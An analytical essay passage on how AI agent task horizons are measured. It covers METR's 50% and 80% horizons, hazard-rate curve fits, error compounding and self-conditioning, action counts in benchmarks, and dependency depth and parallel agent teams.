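The largest ratios probably reflect the conversion more than METR's tests. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, whereas Naam's 26.7 hours is an 80% horizon. METR's 80% horizons have been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. If that still holds, the best measured 80% horizon would be roughly 4.5 to seven hours, or about 20 to 35 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. At 50% success, the gap shrinks to about twelvefold, between 27 hours on METR's tasks and a little over two at OpenAI.

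Critics have offered several other explanations, and Naam responds to some of them in an addendum. One is that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to make an idea work that never could. If 10% of tasks were impossible, an agent would have to pass 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a curve as shallow as the one OpenAI's October figures imply, this would cut its 80% horizon to about a third. If 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just reach 80%. The effect at 50% success is much smaller, so impossible tasks explain more of Naam's gap than of the twelvefold one. Kwa's note for METR describes the same problem in benchmarks, where every model's 99% horizon would be zero if 2% of the tasks were broken.

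Another reply is that people give agents harder work as the agents improve, which can hold the success rate down even while ability rises. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports on the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of this effect, but the two-to-four-hour tasks of October may still have been harder than those of March. People also avoid giving agents work they expect them to fail at, which can push the success rate up.

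The choice of index also matters, because the Epoch index covers mathematics and other subjects as well as software, and a model can be stronger in one than another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on the general index and 164 on its software part, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and 167. Converting the general score would somewhat overrate GPT-6 Astra's software ability and underrate Fable 5.1's. The scores also give some support to another objection Naam considers, that Anthropic, which has not published comparable figures, may be well ahead of the two companies whose data Naam used.

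Part of the remaining gap may come from whose hours are counted. METR counts the hours a newcomer to the project would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the project, the bug that METR would rate at four hours would be a one-hour task on OpenAI's scale. The same agent could then have a horizon four times as long on METR's scale as on OpenAI's.

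## How success falls as tasks get longer

The distance between an agent's 50% and 80% horizons depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The simplest explanation for the fall is that longer tasks contain more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened earlier, and a single mistake ruins the task. Its chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the number of steps at which the agent has even odds:

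*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. When the error rate is small, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth multiplies that length by about ten.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that raising single-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% lets a model finish tasks ten times as long, even though the gain looks like slowing progress on a test of single steps.

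Agents can notice and fix their mistakes, so the assumption that one mistake ruins the task is often wrong. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of those errors, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Repair depends a lot on whether something alerts the agent to the error. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a benchmark set in a simulated world where agents have to survive, every agent that began to starve eventually found food and ate, though recovering from errors often took a lot of trial and error. Agents did worse when no error message prompted them, for example by overlooking details of instructions they had read early on. The compounding formula is therefore better suited to mistakes that nothing alerts the agent to.

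### A half-life measured in human minutes

METR's tasks don't come divided into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord replaced steps with minutes of human completion time. Ord borrowed the idea of a hazard from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines keep running. The hazard is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If an agent's hazard is the same for every minute of human time, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

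*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the agent's 50% horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether someone regards an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

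If the hazard is constant, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third as long as its 50% horizon, because three stretches with an 80% chance of success each give a 51% chance overall. METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data, and preferred the constant-hazard model because it was the simplest that fitted.

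A constant hazard rate fit people less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The results also combined people of different ability, which could produce the same pattern.

### A hazard that appears to fall

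In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one number to Ord's formula:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had a lower hazard overall, but *k* showed no clear trend.

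Ord changed position within two weeks, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. Ord put the typical value at around 0.6. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The table compares the two curves with METR's logistic curve for a hypothetical agent with a two-hour horizon. With a logistic slope of β = 0.86, the agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon. This ratio is in the middle of the range that Kwa and colleagues found.

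| Human completion time | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.4% | 96% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 5% | 11% |

The Weibull curve predicts lower success on short tasks and higher success on long ones than a constant hazard does. The difference at eight hours is large enough that a few dozen different tasks would usually reveal it. The Weibull and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart, because they nearly coincide in the middle, where METR has most of its data. A standard sample-size calculation suggests that distinguishing the two curves in the table would take at least a few hundred different one-minute tasks, or more than a hundred day-long ones.

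METR's existing data don't show clearly whether a Weibull or a logistic curve fits better. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and the logistic for another seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a stricter test, which uses each curve to predict results from task families left out of the fit. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual formula. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best.

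### Different tasks, different hazards

METR's pass-or-fail results don't show when during a run an agent went wrong, so they can't confirm Hamilton's reading of the falling hazard as a reassuring sign that models "get better over time" as they work. The curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, and the hazard can fall from one length to another even if it never changes within any task.

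Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy for an agent and half are hard. Its hazard is constant within each task, but its half-life is eight hours on the easy kind and one hour on the hard kind. These are its success rates:

| Human completion time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

The agent is as likely to fail in the last minute of a task as in the first, although the last column alone could make it look more reliable as it works. A single constant hazard across all tasks would bring success down from 55% at two hours to about 9% at eight, but the actual figure is 25%. It is higher because almost all of the eight-hour successes come from easy tasks.

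Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that whenever an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can reproduce its logistic curve exactly. So can a mixture of tasks in which the hazard rises. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than Hamilton's figures for leading models.

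METR's tasks do vary this much. On about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, six runs either all passed or all failed. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of passing each of these tasks, that would have happened on only about 3% of them. Its 50% success rate therefore comes mostly from differences between tasks, and much less from chance differences between runs of the same task.

How much a user gains by retrying depends on how an agent's successes are spread across tasks. If the agent had a 50% chance on every task, three attempts would solve 87.5% of them. If it always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance on each of the rest, three attempts solve only 62.5%, and no number of attempts can solve more than two-thirds. Retrying also helps only if the user can recognise a correct result.

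Jonas Moss, in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Part of this variation in difficulty probably reflects errors in the human completion times.

The spread also makes "80% success" ambiguous. It can mean an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty for its length, or an 80% chance on a random task of that length. Moss's argument that METR's 80% horizons are too long relies on the second standard, which is harder to meet. Moss originally wrote that METR used the first. People who work with METR replied that METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the curve comes closer to the second. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

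### What a second run reveals

Zhao's method tests whether the hazard is constant by measuring how often two runs of the same task both succeed. With a constant hazard, an agent that does a one-hour task twice faces as much risk as one that does a two-hour task once, so its chance of passing both times should match its success rate on two-hour tasks. If it passes both times more often than that, the hazard must rise, making the second hour of a two-hour task riskier than the first.

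Zhao applied this to METR's public results and found signs of a rising hazard for nine of the ten strongest models in the newer task suite. None of the main analyses clearly showed a falling hazard. But when Zhao used only tasks whose human times were measured, not estimated, none of the ten models showed a clear rise.

It also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, which we can't test with METR's data. A longer task might have a larger codebase or more instructions, which would make it harder from the start. An agent would then do badly on long tasks even if its hazard never rose during any of them. Testing this assumption requires a task whose steps someone can grade individually.

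### When the plan is supplied

Sinha and colleagues built such a task to separate carrying out a plan from making one. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and no knowledge beyond the dictionary and simple addition.

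Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without room to reason before answering, they soon made mistakes. By turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in this part of the study, had less than a 50% chance of having got every total right. With a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though both were nearly perfect at the start.

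Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so earlier errors don't explain the drop. The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly when they did only one of the two. Most of the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total.

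Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Adding errors lowered it further. A model that sees its own mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones, which they call self-conditioning. This may be because language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

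Model size helped with only one of these problems. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but they still got worse when it contained more errors. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, since they sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing them only the most recent turns helped more, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on turns before those.

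Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did not show the effect. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all correct or all wrong. Their training may have made them less likely to imitate the preceding text. They were also given only the earlier answers, not their earlier reasoning, and seemed to work out each turn afresh.

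The researchers then gave models many words in a single turn and looked for the largest number of words the models could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The models in the table date from 2025. The last column applies the compounding formula to the results.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | about 1 in 2,000 |
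| Grok 4 | 384 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | about 1 in 540 |

All four would have scored nearly 100% on a one-step test. Adding numbers is very different from running a software project, though, and Sinha and colleagues regard success at the addition task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

They also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed agent runs. They estimated that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research with tools), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop), and 48% on ALFWorld (a text game about household chores). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These figures depend on how the researchers interpreted each failure, and an agent may repeat itself because it is stuck rather than because of self-conditioning.

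### The same steps inside a longer task

Reasoning models can do worse on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous result by one number and adds another. Each chain had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Across 100 chains with eight runs each, the model got those shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

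Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When the lists stayed long but the prompt asked for only 24 results, the model did little better than when it had to give all 48. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b struggled only on longer chains, but its drop was larger. Its success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Both the longer lists and the request for more results seemed to contribute to this drop.

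These experiments contradict the assumption behind the two-run method, at least for arithmetic. Long tasks were harder from early on, which makes a hazard calculated from pass-or-fail results seem to rise more steeply than it does. But the hazard also rose within the long chains. In the first experiment, the share of 48-step runs with every step correct was about 50 percentage points lower than a constant error rate would have produced.

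When Zhao split the task and gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, the model's error rate fell back to about that of a short task. To do this in real work, a user would need a way to check the intermediate result first.

Nobody has run the same comparison on METR's tasks yet, so it is unclear whether agents fail more or less often as they get further into a long software project. Zhao suggests that benchmark designers should record whether each run is still on track at a fixed checkpoint and give agents the same task at two lengths.

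### Why nobody reports a 99% horizon

A user who can check an agent's work may be happy with a 50% or 80% success rate. Someone who lets an agent change a live database will want a much higher one, and there the choice of curve matters a great deal. For the agent with a two-hour horizon, the three curves give these lengths:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 39 minutes | 1 minute 44 seconds |
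| Logistic | 24 minutes | 35 seconds |
| Weibull | 18 minutes | 6 seconds |

The gap can be even wider with real data. Ord reports, from Hamilton's results, that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's. Ord finds the Weibull curve slightly more plausible, but regards the true 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

Measuring horizons at 99% reliability or higher directly would take a lot of tasks. An agent would have to pass about 300 different tasks of a certain length without failing to show, with 95% confidence, that it passes at least 99% of tasks of that length. For 99.9%, it would need about 3,000. METR's 228 tasks are spread over all lengths, and rerunning them would add little evidence. METR gives the number of tasks as one reason it doesn't report a 99% horizon. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes it hard to design them and to time people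 on them.

Broken tasks and occasional failures on tasks that should be trivial also matter more at very high success rates. One of the curves METR tried assumes that agents fail at least 0.5% of the time, however short the task. Under that assumption, no agent has a 99.9% horizon. Such failures affect even the 80% horizon. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks as passes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

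METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, as the 80% horizon has on its tasks. If they do, the shape of the curve determines how far they lag behind it. At the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about 22 months after the 50% horizon under a constant hazard, 28 months under the logistic curve in the table, and 37 months under the Weibull curve.

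## Counting the agent's actions

Counting an agent's actions shows how often it acts, which a time horizon doesn't. For example, two tasks might each take a person an hour, even though one requires correcting a single formula and the other requires sending 60 emails. However, the log of a run contains several different things to count.

### Turns, calls and changes

A model turn is one reply from the model, and it can contain several tool calls or none. A tool call is one command the scaffold carries out for the model. Some calls only use the agent's own notes or calculator, while others interact with the environment, such as a website or a database. Even fewer change anything outside the agent's workspace. The renamed-account run had 98 actions but only two external changes.

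Researchers count an agent's actions in different ways. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) defines a run's length as the number of times the agent goes round its loop. It notes that scaffolds set different limits, such as 40 rounds for RepairAgent and 100 for OpenHands. *DetourBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents search through linked records, counts every request that reaches the environment, including invalid and repeated ones, even if the model sends several in one turn. *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference* (2026) treats every token the model generates as a decision, so a wordy command makes a run longer than a terse one with the same effect.

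Model calls can also outnumber actions. At each step, GTA1, one of the agents in *OSWorld-Human*, calls a model four times to generate candidate plans and once more to choose between them. It then calls a smaller model to find where on the screen to click, so a single click takes at least six model calls.

### One script in place of fifty calls

Suppose an agent has to check whether 50 web services are running. It can check them one at a time, request all 50 checks in one turn, or write a script that does the checking. Leaving out the agent's final report, the counts are:

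| Method | Model turns | Tool calls by the model | Requests to the services |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check per turn | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| All checks in one turn | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| One script | 1 | 1 | 50 |

A cap of 20 tool calls would stop the first agent partway through but wouldn't affect the third, although both do the same thing to the services.

Developers encourage agents to call tools from a script because it saves time and tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding which of 20 employees overspent their travel budget. A model that calls tools directly requests each person's expenses and reads more than 2,000 items, whereas one that uses a script sees only the names of those who overspent. Putting 20 or more calls in one script saves at least 19 passes through the model.

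Anthropic marks each tool call in the log as coming from the model or from a script, so a reviewer can count the two kinds separately. This only works when the script uses the scaffold's tools. If the script contacts the services directly, the log may show just one command.

The number of steps also depends on how the scaffold presents the screen. In one spreadsheet task from *OSWorld-Human*, the same agent took 14 steps when it saw only screenshots. It took 50, the most it was allowed, when the scaffold added a text description of the buttons and cells, and 10 when the scaffold also labelled them on the screenshot. The effect was different in a code-editing task, where the same two additions raised the count from 9 to 13 and then 16. With only one task per application, some of these differences may be due to chance.

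### The fewest actions that would do

The minimum action count is the fewest actions needed to complete a task, regardless of what a particular agent does. Wang, Bai and colleagues put it at eight for buying wireless headphones for under $200. They name four of the actions: searching, filtering by price, sorting by rating and checking out. The other four could be opening a product page, adding the headphones to the basket, opening the basket and confirming the address.

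This minimum depends on what counts as success, the site and the tools. The instruction doesn't require the best-rated headphones, so the agent doesn't need to sort the results. If the first result costs less than $200, the agent doesn't need to filter them either, which leaves six actions. A "buy now" button that replaced the two basket steps would reduce that to five, and if the shop took orders through a single command, the agent would need only one.

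The count also depends on what counts as one action. In *OSWorld-Human*, spreadsheet tasks take a minimum of 13.2 single actions on average, but only 4.5 steps if a series of actions that an agent can perform without looking at the screen again counts as one step.

### Where the optimal solution comes from

Wang, Bai and colleagues suggest getting the minimum number of actions from an expert's demonstration, a program that solves the task, or a formal specification. A demonstration is the weakest of these because it shows only that someone can finish the task in that many actions, and a shorter sequence may exist.

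*DetourBench* finds the exact minimum number of actions by keeping its environments small enough to search completely. A program tries every permitted action from the initial state, then every permitted action from each resulting state, and so on. The minimum is the number of actions on the path to the first successful state it reaches. In one software task with a minimum of 15 actions, all five models succeeded on every attempt, but their averages ranged from 17.0 actions for Claude Opus 5 to 21.7 for GLM-5.2. Neither of those two models repeated a request or made an invalid one. GLM-5.2's extra actions opened valid but irrelevant records.

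Some of that excess may have been unavoidable, because the search program has the location of everything and an agent does not. If five records look alike and only one is relevant, the program opens only that one, while an agent choosing at random opens three on average to find it.

A tight action limit can turn detours into failures. *DetourBench* allows one and a half times the minimum number of actions, and 95 of the 99 failed runs hit that limit. Nearly half of those runs were within two actions of finishing, so a looser limit would probably have raised the success rate.

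For many tasks, nobody can determine the minimum number of actions. A live website has too many states to search. The research problems in RE-Bench have no finished state, so any minimum would depend on the score chosen as a pass. When a task involves negotiating with someone, the number of actions needed depends on how that person responds. If nobody has solved a problem, there is no demonstration whose actions can be counted.

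Even when the minimum number of actions is known, it doesn't show how hard a task is. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), which presents a method for deciding how many steps to allow an agent in training, points out that working through a list can take many calls but little thought, while a difficult question may take only a few steps. *DetourBench* tests this directly. Four models answered 40 questions about legal provisions, with and without a sentence mentioning a page that showed the provisions as they stood on a given date. Average success was 41 percentage points lower without the sentence, even though the page was still available and the minimum number of actions was the same.

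### HORIZON: making tasks longer

Wang, Bai and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON, released in April 2026, to find out how agents fail as tasks grow. They tested two 2025 models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, and collected 3,132 runs.

Depth extension lengthens a task by inserting necessary steps, such as checking a file's permissions before changing it. Breadth extension joins separate tasks into one job. The minimum number of actions for the combined job is the sum of the minimums for the separate tasks, plus any actions needed to coordinate them, such as checking that a robot hasn't knocked over the first stack of blocks while building the second.

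| Domain | Runs | Overall success | Where success broke down | Planning errors, as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 767 | 24.1% | After very little lengthening | 74.9% |
| Operating system | 2,146 | 40.3% | At later levels | 36.7% |
| Database | 84 | 36.9% | At later levels | 79.3% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | Steeply from the first increase | 94.9% |

The overall success rates combine tasks of different lengths, so they don't rank the domains by difficulty. The levels reflect how many subtasks or extra steps the researchers added rather than a count of actions, so the results don't give a number of actions at which agents break down.

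With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 92.6% at the shortest level to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96.3% to 25.9%, 11.1% and 3.7%. The compounding of independent errors explains little of the first drop, because GPT-5-mini should have passed about 86% of the second-level tasks if each simply joined two of the shortest ones. A more likely cause is that the models had to write the whole plan in advance, so they couldn't detect that a gripper had missed a block and try again, as an agent working in a loop could.

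The web and operating-system results have a different weakness, because the researchers started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had already passed. If it passed some of them by luck, its success rate would have fallen on a second attempt even if the tasks had not been lengthened.

Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Planning failures include splitting a job into the wrong steps or doing them in the wrong order, and memory failures include losing track of an earlier instruction. A language model classified the 1,995 failed runs, and its labels agreed well with a human expert's on a sample of 40.

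However, their published breakdowns are by domain and by model, not by task length. Planning errors were the most common kind of failure, but the breakdowns don't show that their share grew as tasks got longer. Running out of usable memory accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 2.2% of Claude Sonnet 4's, which more often misread its surroundings or its instructions. Accumulated errors from earlier steps, which the researchers consider typical of long tasks, made up 0.1% of failures in the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere.

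### UltraHorizon: steps that don't count

In *UltraHorizon* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the agent's task is to explore three invented worlds and work out their hidden rules. The worlds are a grid where stepping on letters changes the agent's score or energy, a system that transforms strings of letters, and a laboratory for breeding alien organisms.

Some models answered very early and others very late, so the researchers tested two settings. With fixed steps, an agent must take 50 steps in the grid or the string system, or 25 in the laboratory, before it can answer. With free steps, it can answer at any time. Steps include only interactions with the world, such as moves and experiments, and not checking the current state, taking notes or running Python code.

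The table gives the range of the models' average tool calls per run. It omits GLM-4.5's fixed-step figures for the grid and the laboratory because they are identical, probably due to a copying error.

| World | Required steps | Tool calls, fixed steps | Tool calls, free steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 50 | 79–90 | 63–138 |
| String system | 50 | 54–99 | 18–25 |
| Laboratory | 25 | 54–71 | 12–133 |

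In the laboratory, more than half of the calls under fixed steps were not counted. Those calls use time and tokens, and an agent that relies on its notes may need them to succeed, but they don't change the world the agent is studying.

Longer runs did not reliably score higher. In the laboratory, DeepSeek-V3 went from an average of 71 calls to 12 when it could choose when to stop, yet its score rose slightly. Luo and colleagues also tested GLM-4.5 with different step limits. Its score in the grid peaked at a limit of 125 steps and was lower at 150, while in the laboratory it scored highest at 25, the smallest limit they tried. The scaffold was partly responsible, since results improved when the agent's history was cleared after growing too long and the agent reread its notes.

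Another test varied the number of hidden rules in the grid and put no limit on how long GLM-4.5 could explore. Its score fell from 34.4% with one rule to 5.6% with five, which the paper attributes mainly to the longer horizon. But its tool calls only rose from about 46 to 88, so the number of calls per rule fell from about 46 to fewer than 18. It may have done worse because it gathered less evidence about each rule.

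### Many chances to act, of unequal weight

An action count measures how many chances an agent has to affect the world, which human time leaves out. If an agent sends 60 emails, any of them can go to the wrong person, however quickly someone could have written them. For this purpose, it makes sense to count only the actions that can change something, as Luo and colleagues do, and leave out notes and calculations.

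Actions still differ greatly in how much they contribute to a task. Runs in *OSWorld-Pro* averaged 55.1 steps, about half of them single clicks. Around 60% of steps made progress on a subgoal, including the 11% that completed one, and the other 40% or so made no progress.

The most damaging action in a run may look like any other in the log. In a *DetourBench* task about dispatching freight, opening an irrelevant record and committing to the wrong shipping plan each use up one action. Two of the six failed runs stopped one action short of success. Another chose the wrong plan and could not have completed the task with any number of further actions. Counting only external changes doesn't solve this problem, because correcting a display name and deleting a customer database would each count as one change.

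## Dependency depth, planning and whether a task can be split

An action count doesn't show whether the actions have to happen one after another. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each take one. A search for a few facts in ten million words can be split up just as easily. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier attempts. If one bug stays hidden until another is fixed, two people can't work on them at the same time.

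### Total work and the longest chain

Researchers work out how far a task can be split by drawing its steps as a graph, with an arrow from one step to another when the second needs the result of the first. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) does this for the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. An agent needs four tool calls: one to look up Google, one to look up Instagram, one to find Instagram's parent company, and one to compare the two companies. The Google lookup can happen at any time before the comparison, but the other three calls have to run in order, so the dependency depth is three.

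Two numbers summarise such a graph: the total work *W* and the longest chain *D*. If every step takes an hour, one worker needs *W* hours, and even an unlimited number of workers need *D* hours. Brent's bound, a result from the theory of parallel computing, covers the cases in between. With *p* workers, the time needed is at most

(*W* − *D*)/*p* + *D*

The proof sorts the steps into *D* rounds so that each step depends only on steps in earlier rounds. A round of *w* steps takes at most (*w* − 1)/*p* + 1 hours with *p* workers, since some workers may be idle in the last hour. Adding up the times for all the rounds gives the bound. The table applies it to four tasks that each contain 100 hours of work.

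| Longest chain | Ten workers, at most | Unlimited workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10.9 hours | 1 hour |
| 10 hours | 19 hours | 10 hours |
| 50 hours | 55 hours | 50 hours |
| 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |

Each of the four tasks would take one person 100 hours. METR's rule would count the first as a one-hour task, but the rule excludes only tasks that split trivially. The other three could all count as 100-hour tasks, even though ten workers would finish one of them about five times as fast as another.

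### What a team of agents gains

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether teams of agents follow this arithmetic. They gave teams of one to five agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. In the highly parallel sets, 18 of the jobs were independent. In the mixed sets, ten formed a chain, and in the highly serial sets, 16 depended on one another. The researchers compared the results with Amdahl's law, a simpler relative of Brent's bound. If a share *f* of the work can run in parallel, *n* agents can be at most

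1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

times as fast as one. They set *f* at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three kinds of set, so five agents could be at most 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times as fast.

When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, the speedups followed the predicted order. Teams on the highly parallel sets were about 2.2 times as fast as a single agent, still below the limit. On the highly serial sets, they were only 1.13 times as fast on average and used 5.83 times as many tokens.

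Teams that divided up the jobs themselves did worse, with a median speed of 0.88 times that of a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files and started jobs before the ones they depended on were ready. The median number of failed tests was 19, compared with four when the researchers assigned the jobs. The agents also spent tokens on messages to each other. Self-organised teams did lose less time waiting for their slowest member, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work.

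Brent's bound and Amdahl's law both assume that sharing work costs nothing. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, identify two costs that a single agent avoids. Each worker has to rediscover things the planning agent already knew, and somebody has to reconcile the workers' results. Splitting a group of subtasks therefore saves time only if

sum of all subtasks > longest subtask + rediscovery + reconciliation

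Suppose a job consists of four 20-minute subtasks. Splitting it saves time as long as the two kinds of overhead add up to less than an hour. If one subtask takes 65 minutes and the other three take five minutes each, the work still totals 80 minutes, but the overhead has to stay below 15 minutes.

Their system reduces both overheads. Each worker starts with a copy of the planning agent's session, and the planning agent writes down shared conventions before the workers begin. On nine tasks, the system finished 2.6 times as fast on average as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To apply the rule, the system must estimate each subtask's length in advance. Lin and colleagues found that language models are bad at predicting their own running time, partly because they give the time a human engineer would need. The system instead has the model predict the length of its output, which models estimate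 much better.

*When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) reports speedups of up to 2.1 times from dividing coding projects along their dependency graphs, with the largest gains on the projects with the densest dependencies. This is compatible with the poor results on serial tasks, because a project can have many dependencies without having a long chain of them. If 100 files each depend only on one shared module, the graph has 100 arrows but a depth of two.

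### The graph depends on the method

Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions. Somebody who keeps a running total needs the result of each addition before doing the next, so the longest chain of dependent additions is 1,023. If many people add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, they still do 1,023 additions in total, but they finish in ten rounds and the longest chain is ten.

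A task's dependency depth should therefore be measured on the method with the shortest chain, just as the minimum action count is measured on the shortest solution. That method is usually too hard to find. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) face this problem with the calculations inside neural networks in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They measure the chain in one method that works, which gives an upper limit on the shortest chain.

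Graphs of real projects also tend to omit some dependencies. Lin and colleagues note that language models drawing the graph usually capture explicit dependencies but miss implicit ones, such as the need for two workers to use the same names for things. In debugging, nobody can draw the full graph until the work is over. The log of a run isn't enough to reconstruct the graph either, because it records the order of the agent's steps but not which steps depended on which.

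In HORIZON, the benchmark of lengthened tasks, Wang, Bai and colleagues define a task's "compositional depth" as the number of nested subgoals or conditional branches. This differs from dependency depth. A sequence of 50 steps in a fixed order has a dependency depth of 50 but a compositional depth of one. Five independent ten-step jobs joined together have a dependency depth of ten and a compositional depth of five.

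### A million steps in a fixed order

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In tests from 2025, leading reasoning models that had to write out the whole solution usually managed five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost always failed with more. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

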